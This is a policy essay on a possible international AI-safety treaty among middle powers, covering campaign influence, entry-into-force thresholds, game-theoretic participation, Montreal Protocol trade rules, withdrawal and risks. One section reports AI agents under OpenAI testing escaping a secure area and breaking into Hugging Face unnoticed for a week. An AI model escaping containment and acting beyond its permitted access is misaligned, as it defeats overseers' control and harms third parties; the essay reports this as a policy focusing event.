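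The industry also has much better access to ministers. lgonza found that British ministers held at least 530 recorded AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since ControlAI mainly approached ordinary members of parliament, but it still suggests that ministers hear more from the industry than from campaigners when they decide what a government will sign.

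Unlike mine makers, people in the AI industry support some of the campaigns. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai have signed the Red Lines call. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories asked for internationally coordinated tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

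This support makes the warnings more credible, because the people giving them know the technology and could lose money from a slowdown. It also divides the movement. When company heads called for a slowdown in September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said the industry could not regulate itself and should be held accountable for harm it had already done.

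Industry money has not stopped at least one campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, from criticising AI companies. In November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), even though the institute's co-founder had helped finance Anthropic. The greater risk is that companies steer governments towards a global agreement that may never come, which would give middle powers a respectable reason to wait.

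### Was the Hugging Face break-in a turning point?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at about the same time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a secure area and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

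Politicians and campaigners quickly used the incident. In August, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) listed it as one of three cases of AI systems going rogue within a few weeks, and asked the EU to lead work on a pause until a global treaty was drafted. American state legislators called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The Call, launched the same day, referred to incidents of this kind.

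But the break-in did not dominate the news the way a plane crash would. Luciana Berger, a British peer who works with ControlAI, told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll to find reports of it. The Call came two months later, and Norway's prime minister cited the companies' own warnings as the reason for his phone calls to other leaders. On 12 September Dario Amodei had called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported the idea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The break-in probably made those warnings believable, but it is hard to argue that it produced the Call alone.

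Even a much worse accident might produce only a modest treaty. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted two conventions, on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping the countries affected. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports. An AI disaster could similarly lead to binding rules on incident reports within months, while limits on development might take years or never come.

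### What the polls show

Many Americans are wary of superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% thought it should never be developed. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, published in October 2025, found that 64% thought developers should wait until it was proven safe, or never build it. The institute has an obvious interest in that result, and both figures predate the incidents of 2026.

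Opinion varies much more among the countries a coalition would need. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries and found that about half of Americans, Italians and Australians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

Public support alone also does not bring a country into a treaty. In a 2018 YouGov poll for ICAN, about two-thirds or more of people in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted their governments to sign the nuclear ban, but none of the four has signed. Governments know that voters who agree with a campaign may still vote based on other issues, such as tax or immigration.

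### Do campaigns win only when little is at stake?

Varda and Popadić argue that governments set norms aside when security is threatened, which is bad news for AI campaigners. The earlier treaties mostly fit this argument. Britain and France gave up landmines, which their armies could manage without, but kept their nuclear weapons. Varda and Popadić add that campaigners can't pressure a powerful state into accepting a norm and have to persuade it, usually through its own civil society. American campaigners can try this, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Independent campaigning is far harder in China, although several Beijing research institutes signed the Red Lines call.

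Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in a commentary for RUSI, a London think tank, that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so in principle every government should be able to support a ban on superintelligence (Browne, 2026). This is persuasive if governments believe that control would fail, though even then a government may want everyone else to stop first. A government that expects to control its own system, or doubts that superintelligence is possible, will see the ban as giving up an advantage.

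Campaigners have a better reply in the movement against nuclear tests. In the late 1950s, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Public alarm about fallout helped push the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ban tests in the atmosphere in 1963, at the height of their arms race. They gave up something they valued because the harm had reached their own voters' children. But they could still test underground, and did so for decades.

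The sceptics' rule is also less discouraging for a coalition of middle powers than for a global ban. Canada and Norway would lose little by agreeing to restrict frontier models. Chip-industry suppliers in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have much more at stake, yet ControlAI's lobbying has focused on Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

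## What rules for entry into force and later accession would work?

An AI agreement could enter into force in two stages. Duties to test models and report incidents could begin once about 20 states had ratified. Limits on supplies could wait until the parties included at least two of the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, the three countries with the most control over chipmaking. Neither stage should require ratification by the United States or China, because either country could then block the treaty by not ratifying it. Rules for joining later are harder to write, since the terms most likely to attract a superpower might also let it weaken the text.

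### How earlier treaties started

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened for signature | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 40 ratifications | December 1997 | 15 months |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 50 ratifications | September 2017 | 3 years 4 months |
| Rome Statute | 60 ratifications | July 1998 | Just under 4 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 ratifications, at least 3 from Council of Europe members | September 2024 | Not in force at the start of 2026, after 16 months |
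| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 ratifications, from parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals | September 1987 | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | 6 years 11 months |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force after 30 years |

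A treaty that needs few ratifications can still be slow to enter into force. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, needs only five. The United States, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan all signed it within six months of its opening for signature, but it still didn't have five ratifications at the start of 2026. The landmine ban needed forty and got them within nine months of the signing ceremony, because campaigners were pressing parliaments to hurry and many governments wanted to be among the first.

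A plain count also does not show which countries have joined. Forty ratifications could bring an AI treaty into force even if none came from a country that makes chips or hosts a large data centre. That would be acceptable for a rule on reporting incidents, which is useful even among a few states, but a rule on withholding memory chips would be pointless without the countries that make them.

### How a condition becomes a veto

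The nuclear test ban treaty has not taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the talks. Britain, China and Russia pressed for a list of this kind because they wanted India, Pakistan and Israel to be bound as well. India said at once that it would not sign. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it still lacks nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already works, but no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

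A threshold based on countries' share of an activity can create the same veto without naming any country. The United States had produced 36.1% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, and Russia 17.4%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9%, enough to meet the threshold. Without Russia they accounted for only 46.5%, which was too little. Russia could therefore demand concessions, and it ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

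A threshold for entry into force would be harder to meet for an AI agreement. All countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022, so any compute threshold above that would require at least one of the two to join. A threshold above 28% would require the United States, because China has only about 10%. Without either superpower, the parties could not meet a threshold based on frontier training unless it were set very low.

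Latin American governments avoided this problem in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of their region. Anduiza (2026) writes in *Latin America's Long Game* that over 20 countries signed at first and every country in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. The treaty set demanding conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every eligible state in the region, but it let any government waive them for itself. It took effect in 1969 among the governments that used the waiver. Cuba was the last to ratify, in 2002, so without the waiver the others might have waited 33 more years.

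### Why early joiners need protection

No world government exists to punish a state for leaving a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asks whether a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In a 1994 article and the 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, he argues that when restraint involves large sacrifices and benefits outsiders as well as members, a self-enforcing treaty tends to attract few members or require little of them.

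To see why, suppose ten middle powers are considering a treaty. Each country that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every country in the group, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that restrained itself alone would lose 5 and gain 1, so none does. If all ten did, each would gain 10 and lose 5, for a net gain of 5.

A minimum-participation clause delays everyone's duties until enough states have joined. If the treaty requires six, the first five can ratify without taking on any duties until a sixth joins. Each member then gets a net benefit of 6 − 5 = 1. If one member's departure would stop the treaty, no member wants to leave, because its net benefit would fall from 1 to 0. But the four outsiders each get 6 without any duties, and joining would reduce that to 7 − 5 = 2, so the treaty stops growing at six members.

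Trade limits can change the outsiders' decision. Suppose the members stop selling certain goods to non-parties, and each outsider loses 1 for every member it can no longer trade with.

| Members already in | Newcomer's result if it joins | Result outside, with free trade | Result outside, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

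With trade limits, the seventh country gains by joining, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. Barrett describes this as tipping, where every country prefers to stay out until membership passes a certain number and prefers to join after that. The minimum-participation clause should delay the treaty's duties until membership has passed that number.

Trade limits usually hurt members too. If each member also lost 1 for every outsider, six members would each end up with 6 − 5 − 4 = −3. The clause would have to require eight countries, which would each get 8 − 5 − 2 = 1. Requiring all ten would prevent free riding, but the last country could then hold out for concessions, and the other nine might abandon the clause and go ahead without it.

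A superpower has much more to lose from restraint. If joining reduced its payoff by 30 instead of 5, it would get 11 − 30 = −19 inside the treaty and 10 − 10 = 0 outside. It would prefer to join only if the ten members imposed losses of more than 29 on it for staying out, instead of 10. The coalition could do that only by withholding something the superpower could not easily replace.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

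The Montreal Protocol is the best real example of trade limits bringing outsiders into a treaty. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Its Article 4 limits trade with non-parties in steps:

1. From 1990, parties could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties.
2. From 1993, they could not export the chemicals to non-parties either.
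3. Also from 1993, they stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products that contained the chemicals.

The rules exempt a non-party that can show it obeys the same limits. A government that dislikes the treaty can therefore keep its trade by obeying the limits without joining. An AI agreement could offer a similar exemption to individual companies, letting members sell chips to an American developer that accepts inspection even if the United States refuses to ratify.

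South Korea, whose companies exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, before the product ban began. China had joined in 1991, and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. The trade rules deserve some of the credit, and Barrett gives them a great deal. But China and India had also held out for money, and they joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. We can't easily tell how well the trade limits would have worked without the fund.

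The ozone treaty also included the United States and the European Community from the start. Together they used more than half of the listed chemicals, so countries that stayed out risked losing access to the world's biggest markets. An AI agreement without the United States and China would lack this advantage, because the biggest market and the best products would be outside it.

The protocol's negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the parties decided this was not feasible, because a customs officer could not tell how a board had been cleaned. Software written by a forbidden AI model would present the same problem. Members could restrict chips and direct access to a model much more easily than what people make with it.

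### Would 20% of the world be enough?

The middle-power agreement that Amadori and colleagues proposed would take effect once its members made up 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. These thresholds are meant to be high enough to put pressure on the superpowers but low enough to reach without them. Members could declare early on that they were willing to act, without bearing the economic cost of trade restrictions while the coalition was still too small to matter.

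The 20 countries on the first list of September Call signatories published by Finland's president are a reasonable starting point for a test, though signing did not commit any of them to a treaty. The table then adds seven more countries one at a time. It uses the IMF's 2026 GDP estimates at market exchange rates and the latest official population figures or UN projections.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
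|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories of the Call | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| Plus Japan | 19.2% | 7.5% |
| Plus South Korea | 20.9% | 8.1% |
| Plus France | 23.7% | 9.0% |
| Plus the United Kingdom | 27.0% | 9.8% |
| Plus Brazil | 29.1% | 12.4% |
| Plus India | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| Plus Indonesia | 33.4% | 33.3% |

The population threshold would be harder to meet than the GDP threshold. The coalition would pass 20% of GDP when Japan and South Korea joined, but would not reach 20% of population until India did. The Call's signatories together with Japan, South Korea, France and Britain would fall slightly short of even a 10% population threshold. If all 27 members of the EU, whose Commission president signed the Call, joined the other signatories, they would together have about 25% of GDP but only 9% of population.

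Japan, France and Britain may be willing to join, since all three appear on the Government of the Netherlands' list of signatories to the Paris declaration, which names the Call among the efforts it builds on. India is on neither that list nor the Call's. India would not have a strict veto, because Indonesia, Nigeria and Mexico could together replace it and bring the larger coalition to 20.2% of world population. But a treaty that needed either India or all three of those countries would give each of the four considerable bargaining power.

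There is a good case for counting population, because a treaty among rich countries would look like the exclusive club that China says it opposes, and large developing countries would have reason to resent rules they had not helped to write. But the threshold does not measure the coalition's ability to affect AI development. The three countries with the most to withhold, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, together have 6.3% of world GDP and 2.3% of world population, far too little to meet either test.

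MIRI has argued that an agreement to stop superintelligence could work without worldwide adoption if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The activation rule would do better to measure control of these resources. The drafters would have to avoid creating a new veto, though. A requirement that parties supply half of the world's high-bandwidth memory would effectively let South Korea stop the agreement from taking effect, and one for the most advanced lithography machines would give the Netherlands the same power.

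The drafters could instead list three products (the lithography machines, the memory and photoresist) and bring the treaty's supply rules into force once the parties supply most of the world's output of any two. No single government could then block those rules by staying out, but Washington could still stop them by persuading two of the three suppliers not to join, and neither Japan nor South Korea signed the Call. Testing and reporting should therefore not have to wait for the supply condition. If the drafters also wanted a GDP threshold, they should fix the base year, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986 consumption, so that a fall in the yen could not delay the treaty.

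### Letting a superpower accept part of the treaty

Tlatelolco also offers a model for dealing with powers that will not join the main treaty, because it has two protocols for outsiders. Under the first, countries with territories in the region, including the United States, agree to keep nuclear weapons out of those territories. Under the second, nuclear-weapon states agree to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all ratified the second protocol between 1969 and 1979. France and China did so in 1974, 18 years before either joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

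An equivalent AI protocol could ask the superpowers not to punish parties for applying the treaty on their own territory, and to let their own companies cooperate with inspectors there. A superpower could accept this without limiting anything it does at home, and it would get no vote on the main text. The protocol's weakness is that it would protect the members' restraint without requiring any from the superpower. Outside powers may also attach their own interpretations, as several did at Tlatelolco, or refuse to sign. South-East Asia's nuclear-free zone opened a similar protocol in 1995, and more than 25 years later none of the five nuclear-weapon states had signed it.

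The agreement could also include some duties that start only when a superpower joins. The parties could test models and share incident reports from the beginning, but limit frontier development only after the United States or China accepted the same limits. Members would give up less at first, and a superpower would get something in return for joining. The agreement could go further and start each superpower's limits only when the other ratified. That would give both the assurance that negotiators wanted from the test ban treaty, without delaying the other members.

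The drawback of conditional duties is that the most important ones might never take effect. Before 2020 the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% and offered to make it 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never judged that they had, so the higher target never took effect. Governments could likewise agree to a conditional limit on AI because they expect it never to apply.

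### Joining before complying

A superpower could not stop all of its restricted AI work on the day it ratified. The nuclear ban treaty handles a similar problem by letting a nuclear-armed state join first and then destroy its weapons under a timed plan. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits, which allowed China and India to join while their industries still depended on CFCs. The delay also let China's CFC output grow during the 1990s, when production in rich countries was collapsing.

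Ten years would be far too long for frontier AI. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow about 11-fold during even a two-year grace period. A plan for a late joiner should freeze its largest training runs immediately and give the late joiner more time only for tasks such as registering chips or passing domestic laws. An immediate freeze makes joining less attractive, but without one, a superpower could use the grace period to finish the model the treaty was supposed to prevent.

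A treaty can start working sooner if governments apply it provisionally, which means they agree to follow some or all of it before they are formally bound. When Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it promised to apply the convention immediately, a month before it took effect for Syria. An American president who wanted to join an AI agreement could apply parts of it while waiting for the Senate to approve it, as far as existing law allowed.

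The next president could also stop applying it, usually at short notice. Provisional application is legally binding, which may put off cautious governments. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, partly because it had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. An AI agreement should list exactly which duties apply provisionally.

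### Changing the text without gutting it

Any limit on training compute will need frequent revision. Under the ordinary rule in the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so members could end up following different limits. The Montreal Protocol has a faster method for chemicals already on its list. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries can adjust the limits for everyone. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment and ratification. AI negotiators could let a majority change a compute threshold in the same way, but require ratification for a new kind of restriction.

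Flexible rules would also give a superpower a reason to join, since it could hope to renegotiate terms it had not helped to write. But it might join in order to weaken them. As a member, the United States would have a vote and considerable influence over its allies' votes, and it could argue that a threshold was out of date and should be raised to a level that no American laboratory had reached.

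Governments can also dilute a treaty to attract a superpower and still fail. The United States refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention because of its rules on deep-seabed mining. In 1994 other governments rewrote those rules to meet most of the American objections, dropping compulsory transfers of technology and giving the largest economy a seat on the body that would decide on mining. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but more than 30 years later the Senate still has not approved the convention, and the United States remains outside it.

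An AI treaty could reduce this risk by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. Lowering a compute threshold might take a two-thirds majority, for instance, and raising it four-fifths. New parties could also have no vote on the core limits until inspectors confirmed their compliance. Making the limits impossible to loosen would be a mistake, because they may eventually become unnecessary. MIRI intends the halt in its draft to last only until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks. A superpower would probably dislike joining without full voting rights, even temporarily, and some middle powers might prefer an American signature on a weaker text. The founders would have to decide in advance how much they would give up for that signature.

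The founders can also control who joins later. Any state can accede to the Mine Ban Treaty, but a country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft the Council's AI convention can join that convention only if every party agrees to invite it. That rule lets the parties keep out a state that seems likely to obstruct them. It also lets a single party keep out China for reasons unrelated to AI, so a coalition would be better served by admitting any state that meets strict conditions.

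### Rules for leaving

Parliaments are more willing to ratify a treaty their country can leave, and a superpower would almost certainly insist on a way out. Even MIRI's 15-article draft, which was written to prevent human extinction, includes an article on orderly withdrawal and another on amendment, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

A notice period gives limited protection against withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving, but this did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice. The United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so other governments could not rely on American promises for longer than one presidency. A year is also long enough in AI for a party to prepare a training run and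 start it the day its withdrawal takes effect.

An AI agreement could make an opportunistic exit less rewarding. A state that left would immediately face the same trade limits as any other non-party, and chips it had bought as a member would remain open to inspection. Five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty without losing anything they had gained from it. But fewer cautious governments would join if the rules were harsher, as with Amadori's exit penalties.

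Early joiners need one more protection in case others leave. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless the text says so. In the ten-country example, a treaty that began with six members could shrink to four, leaving each with 4 − 5 = −1. The supply rules should therefore pause automatically if the parties no longer control two of the three chipmaking products. That would give the Netherlands some assurance that it would not be left withholding machines alone if South Korea and Japan left.

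## Would an agreement without the superpowers do more harm than good?

An agreement on testing, reporting and inspection would probably do little harm, but one to withhold chips or chipmaking machines could do a lot of harm by provoking the United States and slowing American developers more than Chinese ones. The nuclear ban treaty is the best test of such fears. NATO governments predicted in 2017 that it would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so far there is little evidence that it has.

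### Did the nuclear ban damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

On 20 September 2017, the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) opened for signature, NATO said a ban without any nuclear-armed state would not reduce arsenals. It said the ban risked "creating divisions and divergences" when governments needed a united response to North Korea, and risked undermining both the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the inspections that support it. Russia took the same view, and Deep Cuts' *TPNW and NPT* quotes Russia's warning of "irreparable damage".

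Critics of the nuclear ban feared that countries would join it and then leave the older Non-Proliferation Treaty to escape its inspections. No party to the ban has left the older treaty. SIPRI's *The NPT and the TPNW* argues that the ban obliges its parties to keep their existing inspection agreements and gives them no legal excuse to leave. The Toda Peace Institute's *Does the TPNW contradict or undermine the NPT?* adds that Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco also prohibits nuclear weapons, and nobody treats it as a rival to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics also feared that the ban would weaken allies' faith in American nuclear protection and drive them to build their own weapons. That would require the ban to influence Washington more than it influenced the allies, which is hard to imagine.

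The claim about divisions is harder to dismiss, because the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have failed to agree on a final document at both review conferences since the ban. Sultan, in *Nuclear Ban Treaty*, had warned that the ban could affect the first, which the pandemic delayed until 2022. That conference failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The 2015 conference had also failed, two years before the ban existed, when the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

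The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no agreement and did not put the text to a decision.

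The review conference's final draft still mentioned the nuclear ban, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but the American delegate said his government had been "prepared to join the consensus document". If the United States, the ban's fiercest opponent, could accept a text that mentioned it, the ban did not cause the conference's failure.

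The nuclear ban might have done subtler damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving supporters of disarmament an alternative to it. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, noticed widespread indifference to the review conference's final draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, but links it to how weak the draft had become. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, which had all championed the ban, were still negotiating at the same conference and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had been too inflexible.

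NATO has softened its language on the nuclear weapons ban. Its *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026) rejects attempts to delegitimise nuclear deterrence and says the ban does not change NATO members' obligations, but no longer says that the ban undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The allies may still believe that it does. The European Leadership Network's *Why the NPT and TPNW must work together to prevent nuclear insecurity*, written before the conference, notes that critics still make that claim.

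An AI agreement would have less to undermine than the nuclear ban did, since no treaty on frontier AI binds the United States and China. The ban is a weaker guide to what would happen if members withheld supplies, because its parties had nothing to withhold.

### Would it restrain only the careful?

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty argues that a halt has to cover every country, because "if only cautious actors stop," others will continue towards superintelligence. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both superpowers, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

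By that reasoning, a pause in Canada or Norway would achieve almost nothing. It would also do little harm, since even halving all AI computing outside the superpowers would cut the world total by only about 4.5% after leakage. Self-restraint by middle powers is therefore more likely to be ineffective than harmful.

Supply limits are riskier. An embargo on South Korean memory chips would mainly hurt American developers, and a year of it could erase a six-month American lead and put Chinese developers ahead. People who think American laboratories are more careful, or more accountable to the public, would reasonably call that harm. Exempting developers that accepted inspection would help only if the US government let American companies accept it, and Chinese developers would keep working in the meantime.

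### Would it give false reassurance?

DW's *NATO dismisses new anti-nuclear UN treaty as risky* (2020) reports that NATO complained the ban would not eliminate "a single nuclear weapon" and lacked rigorous verification. The equivalent argument about AI is that voters who heard that 40 countries had signed a treaty on dangerous AI would conclude that somebody was dealing with the problem.

The worst case of false reassurance in arms control involved a treaty that the superpowers had joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its founding parties, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments could take reassurance from the Soviet signature, but nobody could be misled in that way by an AI treaty that the United States and China had publicly refused to join. The nuclear ban treaty has not made its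 supporters complacent either, since their meetings are largely about how fast the danger is growing.

A certificate approving a model would be more misleading than the treaty itself. If members tested American models and approved them for sale, a developer could advertise the approval while training a far more capable model that no inspector had seen. Members could make approvals less misleading by limiting each one to a specific version of a model and specific risks, and by publishing what they had been unable to check.

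### Would it split the world's AI rules and harden opposition?

Countries are already splitting into groups over AI: the United States has Pax Silica, and China has its own AI organisation. A third group with its own tests and export controls would add to the paperwork and the suspicion. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, suggests limiting the damage through "functional equivalence", under which countries keep different rules but accept each other's where they give the same level of safety. If the agreement included such a clause, a model that had passed a sufficiently strict American test would not need a second one in Finland. The clause would not, however, make a shared export embargo look less like the act of a bloc.

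One possible harm is that an agreement would harden the superpowers' opposition. The nuclear-armed states fought the treaty banning nuclear weapons, without much success. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of taking effect, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, telling them they had made a strategic error and should withdraw. None did, and the treaty got its last required ratification within days. The United States did not follow the letter with sanctions, probably because the treaty affected it so little.

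The International Criminal Court got much harsher treatment after it threatened to prosecute Americans and Israelis. The difference suggests that the superpowers mostly tolerate treaties they can ignore. Some hostility to an AI treaty already exists, since President Trump rejected "globalist" control before anyone had drafted one. A duty to report incidents could hardly make his position worse, but an embargo might lead Congress to see any international AI rule as a threat.

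### Would it fix the wrong definitions?

Critics' strongest evidence against the MIRI draft is its own admission that many of its numbers are guesses. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². But better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval.

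MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces better AI methods. A middle-power coalition could not do this because most of that research happens in the United States and China. The coalition would instead have to lower its compute threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same capabilities, and the threshold would soon cover ordinary university and business projects too.

Old definitions can also be politically hard to change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Its parties have never amended it, so India can join only by giving up its weapons. Critics made a related complaint about the nuclear ban, whose minimum inspection standard dates from the early 1970s, although more than 130 countries had accepted a stricter one. SIPRI replies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no inspection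 standard, and that the ban forbids countries from lowering their existing standards.

The remedy is to keep numerical thresholds out of the main text. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A coalition could copy this procedure, but it would still need people who could tell when a threshold was out of date, and the best evidence would be held by laboratories outside its members' jurisdiction.

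### Would members lose access to frontier AI?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), finds that middle powers are already less willing to regulate strictly because they worry about access to frontier technology. The worry is reasonable, since Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulators, though no government had told it to withhold them.

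Companies that leave a market over regulation sometimes comply and return. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. A coalition that accounted for a quarter of a developer's sales would have more leverage than Italy did. But adding a privacy notice costs a developer much less than delaying a model.

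Staying out of a treaty does not guarantee access to AI models, as allies learned from the American order of June 2026. A treaty that required testing might delay members' access to some models by weeks or months. If members withheld supplies, they could lose all access to the models long before any slowdown in AI development made those countries safer.

### How do the alternatives compare?

The table sets four alternatives beside a coalition agreement.

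| Option | Who has to agree first | Would it limit the superpowers? | Main risk | Can it proceed alongside a coalition text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreement | Middle powers | Only through supplies, customers and data centres abroad | Retaliation | – |
| Treaty led by the United States and China | Both superpowers | Yes | It may never start | Yes, if the coalition text gives way to it |
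| Text kept ready for a crisis | A group of drafters | Only if they sign after a crisis | The crisis comes too late to help | Yes, and the same draft could serve |
| Pooled AI capacity | Governments that pay for it | No | High cost, and more AI development | Yes with testing rules, hardly with supply limits |
| Technical cooperation | Government institutes and companies | Only voluntarily | Companies can stop cooperating | Yes |

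**A treaty led by the United States and China** would do the most if it existed. MIRI expects the two could bring in nearly every other country. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, each with a veto. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Middle powers would have little say, because the council could amend the treaty by agreement among its own members, and the other parties could only make recommendations. But MIRI expects the council to grow, perhaps to include states with "specific leverage over AI development". South Korea and the Netherlands would qualify, and they would be in a better position to ask for seats if they had already coordinated their export rules.

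The usual objection to a coalition is that its diplomats should be working on a deal between the United States and China instead. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that there is little to work on, because the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. MIRI agrees that the political will is missing and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Norwegian diplomats, for example, could do little to change either country's position, and the countries that championed the nuclear ban showed that a foreign ministry can work on two treaties at once. The objection would become serious if Washington and Beijing began real negotiations, because either could then use the coalition's rival text as an excuse to stall. The coalition could guard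 against this with a clause ending its own agreement once a stronger one took effect.

Wilkinson and colleagues themselves propose **preparing a text for use after a crisis**. They argue that governments seldom build lasting rules from foresight alone, and point to the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. Officials would agree on the core of a treaty in advance, including its scope, main duties and danger thresholds, and add modules to suit whatever went wrong. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to a new group of chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons. The United States had a draft ready years before other governments would accept it. Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal in 2009, which is encouraging for countries that want to start without the great powers.

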